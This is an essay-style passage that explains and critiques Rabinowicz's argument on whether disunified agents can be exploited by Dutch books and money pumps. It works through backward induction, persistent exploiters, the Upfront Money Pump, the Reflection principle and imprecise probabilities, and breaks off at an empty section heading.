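# Rabinowicz's "Safeguards of a Disunified Mind": Can Foresight Protect an Agent from Sure Loss?

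## Exploitation and deciding one offer at a time

Philosophers often defend rules of rational belief and preference by pointing to what can happen to people who break them. Someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, or whose preferences run in a circle, may accept a set of offers that together leave her worse off whatever happens. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), Wlodek Rabinowicz, a philosopher at Lund University in Sweden, argues that an agent can be exploited this way only if she decides on the offers one by one, rather than making one decision about all of them together. Such arguments therefore support at most the advice to be coherent if you are going to decide one offer at a time. He also argues, against a popular view, that foreseeing the later offers may not be enough to protect an agent who decides this way.

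### Beliefs as betting rates

Here, a pragmatic argument defends a constraint on beliefs or preferences by appealing to the losses that violating it would bring. Rabinowicz credits the idea to Frank Ramsey, who wrote in "Truth and Probability" (1926) that a person who broke the laws of probability "could have a book made against him by a cunning bettor". Such a book is usually called a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss to whoever accepts them all. It is synchronic if the bookmaker offers the bets at one time and diachronic if he offers them at different times. The counterpart for preferences is the money pump, a series of trades that each fit the agent's preferences but together leave her having paid for what she could have kept for free.

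A bet on a proposition A has a price and pays a stake if A is true. The bet is fair for an agent if she is willing either to buy or to sell it. Her betting rate for A is the price of a fair bet divided by its stake, and on the betting interpretation this rate is her probability for A, written P(A). In an earlier paper, *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rabinowicz gives the example of someone who finds 9 dollars a fair price for a stake of 20 dollars, so her probability is 9/20, or 0.45.

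The method assumes that the ratio stays the same when price and stake grow together. This is reasonable for moderate sums, where twice the money is worth about twice as much to the agent, but less so for very large or very small ones. The method also assumes that she bets in accordance with her beliefs, but not that beliefs literally are dispositions to bet.

Rabinowicz admits a more awkward problem. The natural explanation for taking either side of a fair bet is that its expected value is zero, but that explanation comes from expected-utility theory, and the agent in these arguments violates some of the theory's basic assumptions. He sets the problem aside. It weakens Dutch-book arguments more than it weakens his own thesis, which is about what the schemes need in order to work.

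The exploiter must also know no more than the agent does, because even a rational agent can lose money to a better-informed opponent. The bookmaker needs the agent's probabilities to set his prices, so the agent must know them too. This is already an idealisation, because people are often unsure how strongly they believe something. If he plans to make his offers one after another, she must also know the schedule. In this debate, foresight means knowing the schedule of offers in advance and using that knowledge prudently.

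### A sure loss from three bets

Additivity is a law of probability. If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" must equal P(A) plus P(B). Let A be the proposition that one horse wins a race and B the proposition that a different horse wins it, ignoring dead heats. An agent gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each, but gives "A or B" only 0.7.

A bookmaker now sells her a bet on A with a stake of 100 for 40, and the same bet on B for another 40. He then buys from her a bet on "A or B" with the same stake for 70. All three prices match her betting rates, so she finds every bet fair. She has paid 80 and received 70, so she is down 10 whatever the result. If one of the two horses wins, she collects 100 on one of her bets and pays out 100 on the bet she sold. If neither wins, no stakes change hands.

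| Result of the race | Bet on A, bought for 40 | Bet on B, bought for 40 | Bet on "A or B", sold for 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | +60 | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| B wins | −40 | +60 | −30 | −10 |
| Neither wins | −40 | −40 | +70 | −10 |

The figures illustrate Rabinowicz's general formula, in which the loss is P(A) + P(B) − P(A or B), multiplied by the stake. If the agent had instead given "A or B" a probability of 0.9, the bookmaker would have reversed every transaction and again made 10.

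The prospect of a loss is a reason to obey the laws only if obeying them helps to avoid it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Lehman and Kemeny with independently proving in 1955 that betting rates that satisfy the probability axioms expose nobody to a sure loss, at least when the number of bets is finite.

### The disunification thesis

None of the three bets looks bad to the agent. She loses because she decides on each one separately, without considering their combined outcome. Rabinowicz calls an agent who decides this way disunified. A unified agent makes one choice about the whole package. When the offers arrive at different times, she decides at the start which present and future offers to accept.

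Rabinowicz's central thesis is that a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent does can exploit her only if she is disunified, provided that she is logically and mathematically competent, prefers being better off to being worse off, and acts on that preference. Disunity is not sufficient for exploitation, because someone whose probabilities satisfy the axioms can take the race bets one at a time without running into a synchronic Dutch book.

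The race illustrates the thesis. The agent can accept or refuse each of three offers, which makes eight possible packages. Refusing all three dominates accepting all three, meaning that it leaves her better off in every possible state of the world, here by 10. A competent agent who compares the eight packages will see this, however odd her probabilities are. She might still gamble, for instance by selling the bet on "A or B" and buying nothing, which gains her 70 if neither horse wins and loses her 30 otherwise. But only accepting all three offers guarantees a loss, and she has no reason to do that.

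So the Dutch book shows that her probabilities are dangerous to combine with a habit of deciding on offers one at a time, not that they are irrational in themselves. Rabinowicz concludes that pragmatic arguments support a conditional recommendation, to satisfy the constraint if you are going to decide in a disunified way. Some of the constraints may be rational requirements for reasons other than exploitation, and he thinks the probability axioms have a strong claim to be.

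A possible counterexample involves just one bet. The probability axioms require every logical truth to have probability 1. If an agent gives a logical truth a probability of 0.9, she will sell a bet on it for 90 and be certain to owe 100. If she gives it a probability of 1.1, she will pay 110 for a bet that can only return 100. She loses in both cases, even though she doesn't have several offers to unify.

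Rabinowicz replies that the scheme needs an agent who either fails to recognise the logical truth or does not mind losing money, and his thesis excludes both. The reply is correct, but it shows how heavily the thesis depends on the word "competent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person less than certain of Fermat's Last Theorem, perhaps because she has not heard that there is a proof. By the standard of the thesis, neither she nor anyone else is fully competent. Still, a bookmaker who has heard of the proof knows something that she doesn't, so a bet against her would also break the rule about the exploiter's knowledge.

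### Is the exploited agent confused?

The philosopher Brian Skyrms once took a harsher view of the agent at the races, holding that she is logically confused as well as disunified. She regards the same arrangement as acceptable when it is offered as three fair bets and unacceptable when it is offered as a single deal that costs her 10. This view has some basis in Ramsey, who complained that such a person's choice would depend on the form in which the options were offered to her. David Lewis put the point more bluntly in a passage quoted in Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (2014): she has "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction".

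Rabinowicz answers that she contradicts herself only if the value of a package must equal the sum of the values of its parts. The two often differ. He points out that a knife is more useful than a fork, yet a knife and a fork together are more useful than two knives. Economists call this complementarity, and G. E. Moore made a similar claim about things that are valuable for their own sake. An agent can therefore find each of the three bets acceptable and the whole set a bad deal without making a logical mistake.

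The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example closer to betting. A man has 4 dollars and needs 2 for the bus home. He is offered two bets. In each, he would risk 2 dollars for a chance to win the price of a newspaper. He would happily take either bet but not both, because if he lost both he would have to walk home.

I doubt that these examples fully explain the agent at the races. The man with the bus fare has a reason to value the pair of bets differently, because his last 2 dollars matter more to him than his first 2. The betting-rate method excludes this kind of effect by using only sums over which money has a constant value. In the race, the agent's gain or loss on the package is the sum of her gains and losses on the three bets, so the mismatch in her valuations comes from her probabilities, not from any interaction between the bets. Rabinowicz does establish a more limited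 claim that is enough for his purpose, which is that Skyrms needs additivity of value as a premise, and that a person who rejects it may be mistaken about value but has not contradicted herself.

### Can a unified agent with cyclic preferences choose?

An agent has cyclic preferences when she prefers y to x, z to y, and x to z. Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes several ordinary ways of ending up with such preferences. In an example from Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), you can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two and three. When you can't taste a difference, you prefer less sugar. But you can tell one lump from three, and then you prefer the sweeter coffee. So you prefer one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

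In the case of beliefs, the unified agent could simply refuse the whole package. With cyclic preferences, it is less clear that she can decide on everything together, and Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, thought that she could not. In *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books*, he argued that money pumps fail to prove cyclic preferences irrational, but he still considered them irrational because of the problem they create in a single choice. If the agent is offered x, y and z at once, she will prefer another option to whichever one she picks. No option is best, or even maximal, where an option is maximal if she prefers no other option on the menu to it. Levi held that rational choice requires at least one admissible option, and she has none.

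If this is right, it undercuts the advice to unify. Rabinowicz responds by changing the order of explanation. Instead of starting with preferences and deriving choices from them, he starts with a choice function C. For any menu of options, C picks out those that the agent regards as worthy of choice. To say that she prefers y to x is then only to say that C picks y, and not x, from the menu {x, y}. Her cycle consists of three facts about menus of two:

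- from {x, y}, C picks y;
- from {y, z}, C picks z;
- from {x, z}, C picks x.

None of this determines what C selects from {x, y, z}. If C selects nothing, Rabinowicz calls the cycle vicious, and Levi's complaint is justified. If C selects something, the cycle is benign, and the agent can choose rationally from the full menu even though her choice will not be maximal.

Benign preference cycles are easy to imagine. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz ranks a hundred options by a hundred criteria. The second option beats the first on ninety-nine criteria, the third beats the second on ninety-nine, and so on, until the first beats the hundredth on ninety-nine. Someone who prefers whichever of two options wins on most criteria therefore has a cycle a hundred steps long. Yet the situation is perfectly symmetrical, so someone considering all hundred options together could sensibly judge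 them equally choiceworthy.

Levy uses John Broome's case of Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, mountaineering to staying at home (staying would seem cowardly), and staying at home to visiting Rome. When offered all three, he can happily go to Rome, since that looks cultured and not cowardly.

The reply faces a problem once small payments are involved. Let y − ε stand for having y after paying a small sum ε, and suppose the payments are too small to reverse any of the preferences in the cycle. The menu is now x, y − ε, z − 2ε and x − 3ε, and in pairwise choices the agent prefers each of the last three to the one before it. She will surely not regard x − 3ε as choiceworthy when x is available, because x − 3ε is just x with less money.

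Suppose the set of choiceworthy options were closed upwards, meaning that if it contains an option, it also contains everything on the menu that she prefers to that option. If x were in the set, then y − ε, z − 2ε and x − 3ε would have to be in it too, each in turn. Starting from any other option also leads to x − 3ε. So either nothing on the menu is choiceworthy or the set is not closed upwards. An agent with a benign cycle has to accept that one option can be choiceworthy while another, which she would prefer in a straight choice between the two, is not.

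Gustafsson's book contains a rule with just this feature. The Uncovered-Choice Rule forbids an option only if the agent prefers some rival both to that option and to everything to which she prefers that option. Given x, y, z and x − ε, and assuming that she also prefers y to x − ε, the rule permits x, y and z. It excludes x − ε, because she prefers x to it and also prefers x to z, the only thing she ranks below it. But she prefers x − ε to z, and z is permitted. (Gustafsson is no friend of cyclic preferences. His view is that money pumps do show them to be irrational.)

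How serious this drawback is depends on how closely choices from large menus should follow choices from pairs. Rabinowicz concedes that his approach may look extremely permissive, but he does not think it is too permissive. Decision theorists sometimes assume that a person who chooses y over x in one situation will never choose x when y is available. If someone's preferences among three options form a cycle, any choice from the three breaks this rule. Levy thinks the example of Maurice shows that the rule is implausible.

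One could object that Maurice has no real cycle, because staying at home instead of climbing and staying at home instead of seeing Rome are different options for him, and the cycle disappears once we list them separately. Levy answers with a case in which the two versions of an option differ only in what the agent passed up, and in which she ought to treat them as equivalent. He argues that even then, her choices from pairs do not determine her choice from all three. That seems right as a point of logic, but Maurice had a reason for treating the larger menu differently, and Levy gives no comparable reason in this case. The defence of benign cycles is strongest where something like cowardice, or the symmetry of the hundred options, explains the choice.

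The disunification thesis survives even if a cycle is vicious. A unified agent with a vicious cycle may have no rational choice, but she still has no reason to accept three trades that return her to x with 3ε less, when she could keep x and the money by refusing them all. Unity therefore protects her from being pumped, though it does not determine what she should choose instead.

When offers are spread over months or years, it is often impractical to make one decision about all of them, and foresight is supposed to help. The standard way to use foresight is backward induction. The agent works out what she would choose at the last choice point, uses that prediction to work out what to choose at the one before it, and so on back to the present. She remains disunified, because she still makes each choice only when it arrives, but she takes into account the later choices she predicts will follow.

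## Cyclic preferences: trades that foresight does not stop

The easiest person to pump is a myopic chooser, who treats each offer as if it were the only one. *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an example that Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes introduced in 1955. An academic is offered a full professorship with a salary of 5,000 dollars (x). She prefers an assistant professorship at 6,000 dollars (y) to x because the pay is much better. She prefers an associate professorship at 5,500 dollars (z) to y because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less. For the same reason, she prefers x to z, so her preferences form a cycle.

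The dean knows this, and he takes bribes. For 20 dollars he swaps her full professorship for the assistant one. For another 20 he swaps that for the associate one, and for a third 20 he gives her back the full professorship. If each bribe is ε, she goes from x to y − ε, then to z − 2ε, and then to x − 3ε. As long as the bribes are too small to reverse her preferences, she prefers what she gets in each swap to what she gives up. She ends with the job she started with and 60 dollars less, and the dean can repeat the same swaps.

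### Stopping after one trade

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that the pump works only on someone who doesn't foresee where the trades are heading, since an agent who does can turn them down. Rabinowicz quotes his remark that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders". The objection is serious because the agent is supposed to know as much as the exploiter.

Suppose the academic knows all three offers in advance and is a sophisticated chooser, a disunified agent who uses backward induction. She starts with the last offer. If she held z − 2ε, she would trade it for x − 3ε. So accepting the second offer would lead to x − 3ε, while refusing it would leave her with y − ε. She prefers y to x and would also have paid less, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her y − ε, and refusing it leaves her with x. She prefers y − ε, so she accepts the first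 offer and refuses the second.

Schick is therefore right about this pump, although the agent doesn't refuse to trade altogether. She makes an ordinary purchase, paying 20 dollars for a job that she prefers to the one she had. Longer pumps of the same kind also fail. If a refusal always ends the series, she can keep x by refusing the first offer, and she correctly predicts what accepting it would lead to. So she will accept only if she prefers that result to x.

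### A dean who keeps asking

This defence depends on what happens after a refusal. In the standard pump, the dean goes away and the agent keeps what she has. In 2000, Rabinowicz described a pump with a persistent exploiter, a variant of an idea that Skyrms had used for bets. There are exactly three stages, and if the agent refuses an offer, the exploiter repeats it at the next stage. She can accept or refuse at each stage, which gives eight possible paths, but the result depends only on how many times she trades. No trades leave her with x, one gives her y − ε, two give her z − 2ε, and three give her x − 3ε.

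At the last stage she will accept whatever the dean offers, because she always prefers it to what she holds and no further offers will follow. At the middle stage she takes this into account. If she has already traded once, she will end up with x − 3ε if she trades again and z − 2ε if she refuses. If she has not traded yet, she will end up with z − 2ε if she trades and y − ε if she refuses. In both cases she prefers the result of trading, so she trades. At the first stage, she predicts that she will accept both later offers whatever she does now, so she will end up with x − 3ε if she trades and z − 2ε if she refuses. She prefers x − 3ε, so she trades, and then trades twice more.

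| Stage | What she holds | Final result if she trades | Final result if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | z − 2ε | x − 3ε | z − 2ε |
| Last | y − ε | z − 2ε | y − ε |
| Last | x | y − ε | x |
| Middle | y − ε | x − 3ε | z − 2ε |
| Middle | x | z − 2ε | y − ε |
| First | x | x − 3ε | z − 2ε |

In every row she prefers the result of trading. Refusing reduces the total number of trades by one, so she ends up one step further back in the cycle, and she always prefers to be one step further on. Rabinowicz proves by induction that the same holds for any number of goods and rounds, as long as the accumulated payments never reverse a preference. It makes no difference whether the cycle is benign, because each of her choices is between only two final results.

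So the academic can see what the dean is doing and still pay him 60 dollars. She knows that refusing three times would leave her with x and all her money, but she also knows that she would not refuse three times. If she turned down the first offer, she would end up with the associate professorship for 40 dollars, which she likes even less than the full professorship for 60.

### Trusting yourself after a mistake

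The weak point in this argument is backward induction, which requires the agent to predict what she would do at every point in the problem, including points she could reach only by choosing irrationally. Rabinowicz (1998), in *Grappling With the Centipede*, divides the standard objection into two parts. Backward induction assumes that people would still act rationally after a series of irrational moves, and that they would still trust themselves and each other to do so. Neither assumption is very plausible, since someone who has made a mistake has some reason to expect another.

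The pump with repeated offers needs these assumptions. If rationality requires the academic to accept the first offer, she can still hold x at the middle stage only if she has made a mistake. Dougherty presses this objection in *A Deluxe Money Pump* and says Rabinowicz was wrong to claim that it does not apply to his "short money pump". But Rabinowicz made that claim about the standard pump, where it is correct. In that pump, the last offer is the only one she can reach only by moving irrationally, and what she should do about it doesn't depend on any prediction.

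Dougherty's criticism of the pump with repeated offers still stands. Rabinowicz suggests that in a short series, an agent who is firmly convinced of her rationality could dismiss a lapse as an isolated mistake. As Dougherty replies, this doesn't cover agents who are less sure of their rationality. He adds that someone imagining herself after two irrational refusals might well conclude that she would be disposed to make a third.

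*Money-Pump Arguments* shows how such doubts could block the pump. Suppose the academic expects that if she accepted the first offer, she would irrationally refuse the other two and end with y − ε, and that if she refused the first offer, she would accept the other two and end with z − 2ε. She prefers z − 2ε, so she should refuse the first offer. Accepting it would then be irrational, so she expects to behave irrationally only after an irrational choice. Her expectations are consistent, and she can be rational at every point she actually reaches.

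Her escape from the pump is odd, because she has paid 40 dollars to move from the full professorship to the associate one, which she likes less. But she has not paid for something she could have kept for free, so the proof that a rational agent must be pumped has failed.

Dougherty avoids backward induction by giving the agent one unit each of x, y and z, then offering to swap a unit of x for y, of y for z, and of z for x, charging her for the first swap. Each swap improves her final holdings whatever she does about the others, so dominance favours accepting all three, and she ends with the same goods and less money. He admits that this works only if the goods come in units, her preferences between units do not depend on how many she already has, and accepting one swap does not influence her later decisions.

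### When every recommended move is the last

Rabinowicz's own solution was to look for decision problems in which backward induction needs weaker assumptions. A problem is BI-terminating if, at every choice point, the move that backward induction prescribes ends the problem. The pump with repeated offers is not BI-terminating, because backward induction prescribes accepting the first offer, after which two more offers follow.

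An argument by contradiction can get around the objection even in BI-terminating problems. The objection may seem worse there because the prescribed move always ends the problem, so an agent can reach a later choice point only by making a move that backward induction forbids. The argument starts by supposing that it would be rational to carry on instead of stopping. Then an agent who carries on has made no mistake and has no reason to lose trust in herself. If that trust leads to the conclusion that she should have stopped, the supposition was false. The argument assumes only that she stays rational, and keeps trusting herself to be rational, for as long as she has done nothing irrational.

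A similar idea appears in game theory. In the Centipede Game, two players take turns, and each can end the game on any of their turns. In *On the Centipede Game*, Aumann (1998) proved that the first player will end it immediately if it is common knowledge at the start that the players will choose rationally at the points they reach. The proof doesn't require any assumption about points they don't reach.

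*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) adapts the game for a single agent with cyclic preferences. The problem resembles the standard money pump, except that the trades go round the cycle in the opposite direction and the agent receives ε each time instead of paying it. In terms of the example, the dean offers the academic a series of jobs, each of which she likes less than the one she holds at the time, and pays her 20 dollars for each trade. The first offer is z + ε for x, the second is y + 2ε for z + ε, and the third is x + 3ε for y + 2ε. The payments are too small to change her preferences, and any refusal ends the series.

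She would refuse the third offer, because she prefers y + 2ε to x + 3ε. Knowing this, she would refuse the second, because she prefers z + ε to y + 2ε. She therefore refuses the first and keeps x. Accepting all three offers would have left her with the same job and 60 dollars more. Every refusal ends the problem, so the result does not depend on her still trusting herself to choose rationally after a mistake.

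But the dean has gained nothing from her. In *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, Rabinowicz suggests that forgoing a sure benefit is just as bad as accepting a sure loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* rejects this comparison with an infinite series of offers. At each step, someone offers you a little more money, and you can stop at any time and keep what you have. If you never stop, you must give it all back and pay a bit extra. Wherever you stop, you could have had more by stopping later. Anyone who prefers more money to less will therefore forgo a sure benefit, and that preference is surely not irrational.

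This is a good reason not to treat every forgone benefit as a sign of irrationality, but it doesn't explain away the one in the centipede. The infinite series causes trouble because it has no best stopping point. The centipede has only three offers, and someone without cyclic preferences who preferred x with more money to x with less could go through them and collect the 60 dollars whenever that was the best result available. Still, a forgone benefit is not exploitation, because exploitation requires the exploiter to come away with the agent's money.

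### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, found a BI-terminating problem in which he does. They call it the Upfront Money Pump. The agent holds x, and the exploiter has up to three offers for her:

1. She can pay ε and keep x, which leaves her with x − ε.
2. If she refuses, she can trade x for z.
3. If she refuses again, she can trade x for y.

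Accepting any offer ends the series, and refusing all three leaves her with x for free. Only the first offer involves a payment, and ε is small enough that she prefers x − ε to z.

If she reached the third offer, she would accept it, because she prefers y to x. At the second offer, her choice is therefore between z now and y later, and she would take z. At the first offer, her choice is between x − ε now and z later. She prefers x − ε, so she pays the dean 20 dollars to keep the job she already had.

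*Money-Pump Arguments* gives a version of the proof by contradiction. Suppose she could reach all three offers without choosing irrationally. She would then be rational at the third offer and take y. At the second offer she would know this, so refusing z would mean ending with y, which she likes less. Refusing z would therefore be irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

Now suppose that she could at least reach the second offer without choosing irrationally. She would still be rational there, and since refusing z would be irrational, she would accept it. She could predict this at the first offer. Refusing to pay would then get her z, but she prefers x − ε to z, so refusing would be irrational. This again contradicts the supposition, so she cannot rationally refuse the first offer.

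Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that accepting the first offer is clearly rational if she expects that she would otherwise take z, and that she may well expect this. This is their reply to the worry that accepting could be irrational too, which would leave her with no rational choice.

The kind of doubt that blocked the pump with repeated offers cannot block the Upfront Money Pump. With repeated offers, the agent could refuse the first one because she feared what she would do after accepting it, but in the Upfront Money Pump nothing happens after she accepts. She would have a reason to refuse only if she expected to end with something better than x − ε, such as x itself. But if that expectation made it rational to refuse, she would go on to choose rationally and end with z, so the expectation would be wrong.

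The sum can be large. Suppose that at every step of the cycle she would pay one cent more for the option she prefers, however much both options already cost. The exploiter can begin by asking for 1,000,000.02 dollars to let her keep x. If she refuses, he offers z for a cent less, then y for a cent less than that, and so on through about a hundred million offers. At the last one she would pay a cent to exchange x for y. Reasoning backwards from there, she should accept the first offer and pay over a million dollars for something she already has. This requires unusually stable preferences, since very few people would still care as little about a cent, or as much about the difference between two jobs, after losing all their savings.

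The Upfront Money Pump also corrects Rabinowicz's earlier work. In his 2001 paper, he held that an agent with cyclic preferences can be exploited only in a problem that is not BI-terminating, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz note that much the same remarks appear on page 372 of *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*. The correction helps the 2014 paper's case against foresight, which no longer has to rest on the more questionable form of backward induction. The disunification thesis still stands, since a unified agent could refuse all three offers.

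### A more cautious use of foresight

A sophisticated chooser might try to protect herself with an extra rule, and *Money-Pump Arguments* discusses one called self-regulation. Roughly, she must avoid, if she can, any option that might lead to a result she would not have chosen if all the possible results had been available together. She would never choose x − ε from a menu that included x, so under this rule she must refuse the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump. She would then end with z, and the exploiter would get no money.

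Gustafsson's main reply is that the proof by contradiction still applies to the agent. He also constructs a pump that self-regulation does not stop. The agent holds a lottery ticket that gives her an equal chance of x, y or z. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to leave her alone with the ticket if she pays him ε. If she refuses, he will offer her the next good in the cycle for 2ε after the draw: y if she has won x, z if she has won y, or x if she has won z.

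Whatever she wins, she will accept that later trade. So if she refuses to pay now, she gets an equal chance of y − 2ε, z − 2ε or x − 2ε, which is the original lottery with 2ε less. If she pays now, she gets the original lottery with only ε less, so she prefers to pay, even though she could have kept the ticket for nothing. Self-regulation cannot help, because she would rather have the free ticket than either of these results but predicts that she will not end up with it.

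## Changing beliefs and other departures from expected utility

An agent can have well-ordered preferences, and probabilities that obey the axioms at every moment, and still face a sure loss because of how she expects her beliefs to change. The principle she violates is Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen defended in 1984. It requires your present conditional probabilities to agree with your hypothetical future ones. If P is your probability now and P′ is your probability at some later time, then for any number k,

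P(A | P′(A) ≤ k) ≤ k,

and the same holds with ≥ or = in both places. Roughly, if you suppose that you will later think A unlikely, you should think A unlikely now on that supposition.

This makes sense when you expect to learn something. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher (1992) imagines someone who can make a coin land however he likes and will tell you the result in advance. You know that his answer will make you certain of heads or certain of tails, and you already trust whichever opinion results.

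Reflection is much less sensible when you expect your judgement to get worse. In Maher's main example, you are sure that you can't drive safely after ten drinks, and equally sure that after ten drinks you would think you could. If you know that you will have ten drinks tonight, Reflection requires you to be certain, while still sober, that you will be able to drive safely afterwards.

He also imagines a drug that will make you certain how a coin will land without giving you any information about it. A bookie will pay you 1 dollar for a correct guess and charge you 2 for a wrong one. If you satisfied Reflection, you would think you could make money by taking the drug and betting on whatever it made you believe. A reasonable person would expect to win only half the time. Rabinowicz agrees that obeying Reflection in such cases seems clearly unjustified.

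### Selling a bet back too cheaply

Yet van Fraassen proved that anyone who violates Reflection is open to a diachronic Dutch book. Rabinowicz illustrates this with the philosopher David Christensen's example of an agent who suspects that she will later underestimate the probability of A. Let E be the proposition that her later probability for A will be at most 1/2. She gives E a probability of 1/5, and her probability for A given E is 3/4, although Reflection allows at most 1/2.

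Today the bookie offers to sell her two bets, and he may offer to buy a third from her later:

1. a bet on E, with a price of 1 and a stake of 5;
2. a bet on A conditional on E, with a price of 15 and a stake of 20 (if E is false, he cancels the bet and refunds the price);
3. later, and only if E is true, a bet on A with a stake of 20, which he offers to buy from her for 10.

The first two prices match her present betting rates of 1/5 and 3/4. If E is true, her later probability for A will be at most 1/2, so she will be willing to sell the third bet for 10. She loses 1 in every case.

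| What happens | Bet on E | Conditional bet on A | Later sale | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E is false | −1 | 0 | no offer | −1 |
| E and A are true | +4 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| E is true, A is false | +4 | −15 | +10 | −1 |

When E is true, she has in effect bought a bet on A for 15 and sold it back for 10. That costs her 5, and she wins only 4 on the bet on E.

### A bookie who does not go home

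Maher, who credits the point to Isaac Levi, replied that an agent who knows the schedule will refuse today's bets. She can see that buying them will lead to a loss of 1. If she refuses them and the bookie gives up, she loses nothing.

Maher argues, by comparison with a tax, that the betting rates of an agent who violates Reflection don't commit her to accepting fair bets. Suppose you think rain is as likely as not, and someone offers you an even bet on it. If you had to pay tax on your winnings but couldn't deduct your losses, you could turn the bet down without changing your mind about the rain. For this agent, the later sale is like the tax. The bookie could make her doubt that he will return with the third offer, and she might then buy today's bets. But she would be risking a loss for a possible gain, which is not irrational.

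Skyrms (1993), in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, asked why the bookie should go home when she refuses. His paper is about a neighbouring principle, conditionalization, under which someone who learns E should move to the probability she previously gave A conditional on E. Rabinowicz applies the same answer to Reflection. Suppose the bookie is a persistent exploiter, so that if E is true he will offer to buy the third bet whether or not she bought the first two. She knows that she will sell it to him. By her present probabilities, the bet will then be worth 15 and she will get 10 for it, so the later sale has an expected value of

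P(E) × (10 − P(A | E) × 20) = 1/5 × (10 − 15) = −1.

Refusing today's bets therefore leaves her with a gamble that has the same expected value as the sure loss, rather than returning her to where she was before she met the bookie.

| What happens | Her probability for it | Result if she buys today | Result if she refuses today |
|---|---|---|---|
| E is false | 4/5 | −1 | 0 |
| E and A are true | 3/20 | −1 | −10 |
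| E is true, A is false | 1/20 | −1 | +10 |
| Expected value | | −1 | −1 |

The bookie breaks the tie by paying her a small reward ε for each bet she accepts, where 3ε is less than 1. With these rewards, buying both of today's bets improves her expected result by 2ε, so she buys them. If E turns out to be true, she also sells the third bet and loses 1 − 3ε overall. If E turns out to be false, she loses 1 − 2ε. Skyrms writes that foreseeing the loss "does not help."

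Rabinowicz describes the agent's reasoning as an appeal to dominance, which is right only if the "states" are her possible later decisions. Buying today's bets raises her expected result by 2ε whether or not she will sell the third bet. But buying does not dominate refusing if the states are the facts about E and A. As the table shows, refusing is better in two of the three cases, and she gives those two a total probability of 17/20. She buys because she values gambles at their expected value, as the betting-rate method assumes.

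Even so, she needs to believe only that buying today won't affect whether the bookie makes the later offer or how she responds to it. The first belief follows from his persistence. She doesn't need to predict her response, so the scheme avoids the doubts about backward induction that arose for the money pump with repeated offers.

The belief that her response will stay the same could be false. If buying today's bets would cause her to turn down the later offer, she could escape the sure loss. Rabinowicz warns against relying on this, because buying today could just as easily make her more willing to sell later. A single decision about all three bets would protect her without relying on luck.

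Levi raised a further worry, which Skyrms discusses, that coming back might be a bad deal for the bookie, in which case the agent could ignore the threat. Skyrms shows that it would be a good deal. Suppose the bookie starts with the same probabilities as the agent and updates by conditionalization. If E is true, he will think the bet on A is worth 15 but offer only 10 for it, so he expects to gain 5 even if she has refused everything else.

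None of this means the drinker should trust her drunken opinion. Skyrms agrees with Maher and Levi that rationality doesn't require coherence at all costs. He doesn't think Ulysses should have become certain of safe sailing on hearing the Sirens just so that his later change of mind would follow the rule. Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* proposes a test that separates the two kinds of Dutch book. An agent is incoherent only if she would accept as fair a set of bets that would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. On this test, the argument for the probability axioms succeeds but the argument for Reflection fails.

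### Two bets and a range of probabilities

Foresight sometimes protects a disunified agent. One example involves imprecise probabilities, which philosophers use when evidence is too thin to support an exact number. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? A range, such as 10 to 80 per cent, seems a natural answer.

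Elga argued that perfectly rational agents never have such ranges. He imagined offering someone two bets in quick succession, one that it will rain and one that it won't. In Rabinowicz's version, each bet costs 10, and one pays 25 if a coin lands heads while the other pays 25 if it lands tails. Anyone who buys both pays 20 and receives 25, a sure gain of 5. Elga's main premise was that a rational agent who knows about both offers will accept at least one, since refusing both is worse than accepting both however the coin lands.

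Suppose the agent's probability for heads runs from 0.2 to 0.8, and she maximises minimum expected utility, judging each option by the lowest expected value that any probability in her range gives it. For either bet on its own, that value is 0.2 × 25 − 10 = −5. (Rabinowicz's footnote gives −7.5, apparently a slip; that figure would fit the lower limit of 0.1 in Elga's example.) Elga concluded that she could refuse both bets and so forgo a sure gain.

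Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended her rule. They argued, as Rabinowicz explains, that the agent will accept both bets if she uses backward induction. If she has refused the first bet, the second has a minimum expected value of −5, so she will refuse it too and end with 0. If she has accepted the first bet, accepting the second guarantees her 5 overall, while stopping leaves her with a minimum of −5, so she will accept it. Her first choice is therefore between 5 and 0. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted the correction.

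Rabinowicz adds that she would still forgo the gain if the bookie offered both bets at once and she considered each in isolation. Spreading the offers over time helps her because buying the first bet changes how much the second is worth to her.

Her escape also depends on her decision rule. A more permissive rule lets her choose any option that is best under some probability in her range. The bet on heads is worth buying if the probability of heads is above 0.4, and the bet on tails is worth buying if that probability is below 0.6. Her range includes probabilities on both sides of each threshold, so she may buy or refuse either bet. The rule therefore lets her refuse the first bet and then the second, even if she knows about both.

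Elga considers the suggestion that refusing the first bet should narrow the agent's range of probabilities enough to make her accept the second. He objects that, by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho should make you more confident that it will rain, although you have learned nothing about the weather. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue against Elga that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

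### Paying not to find out

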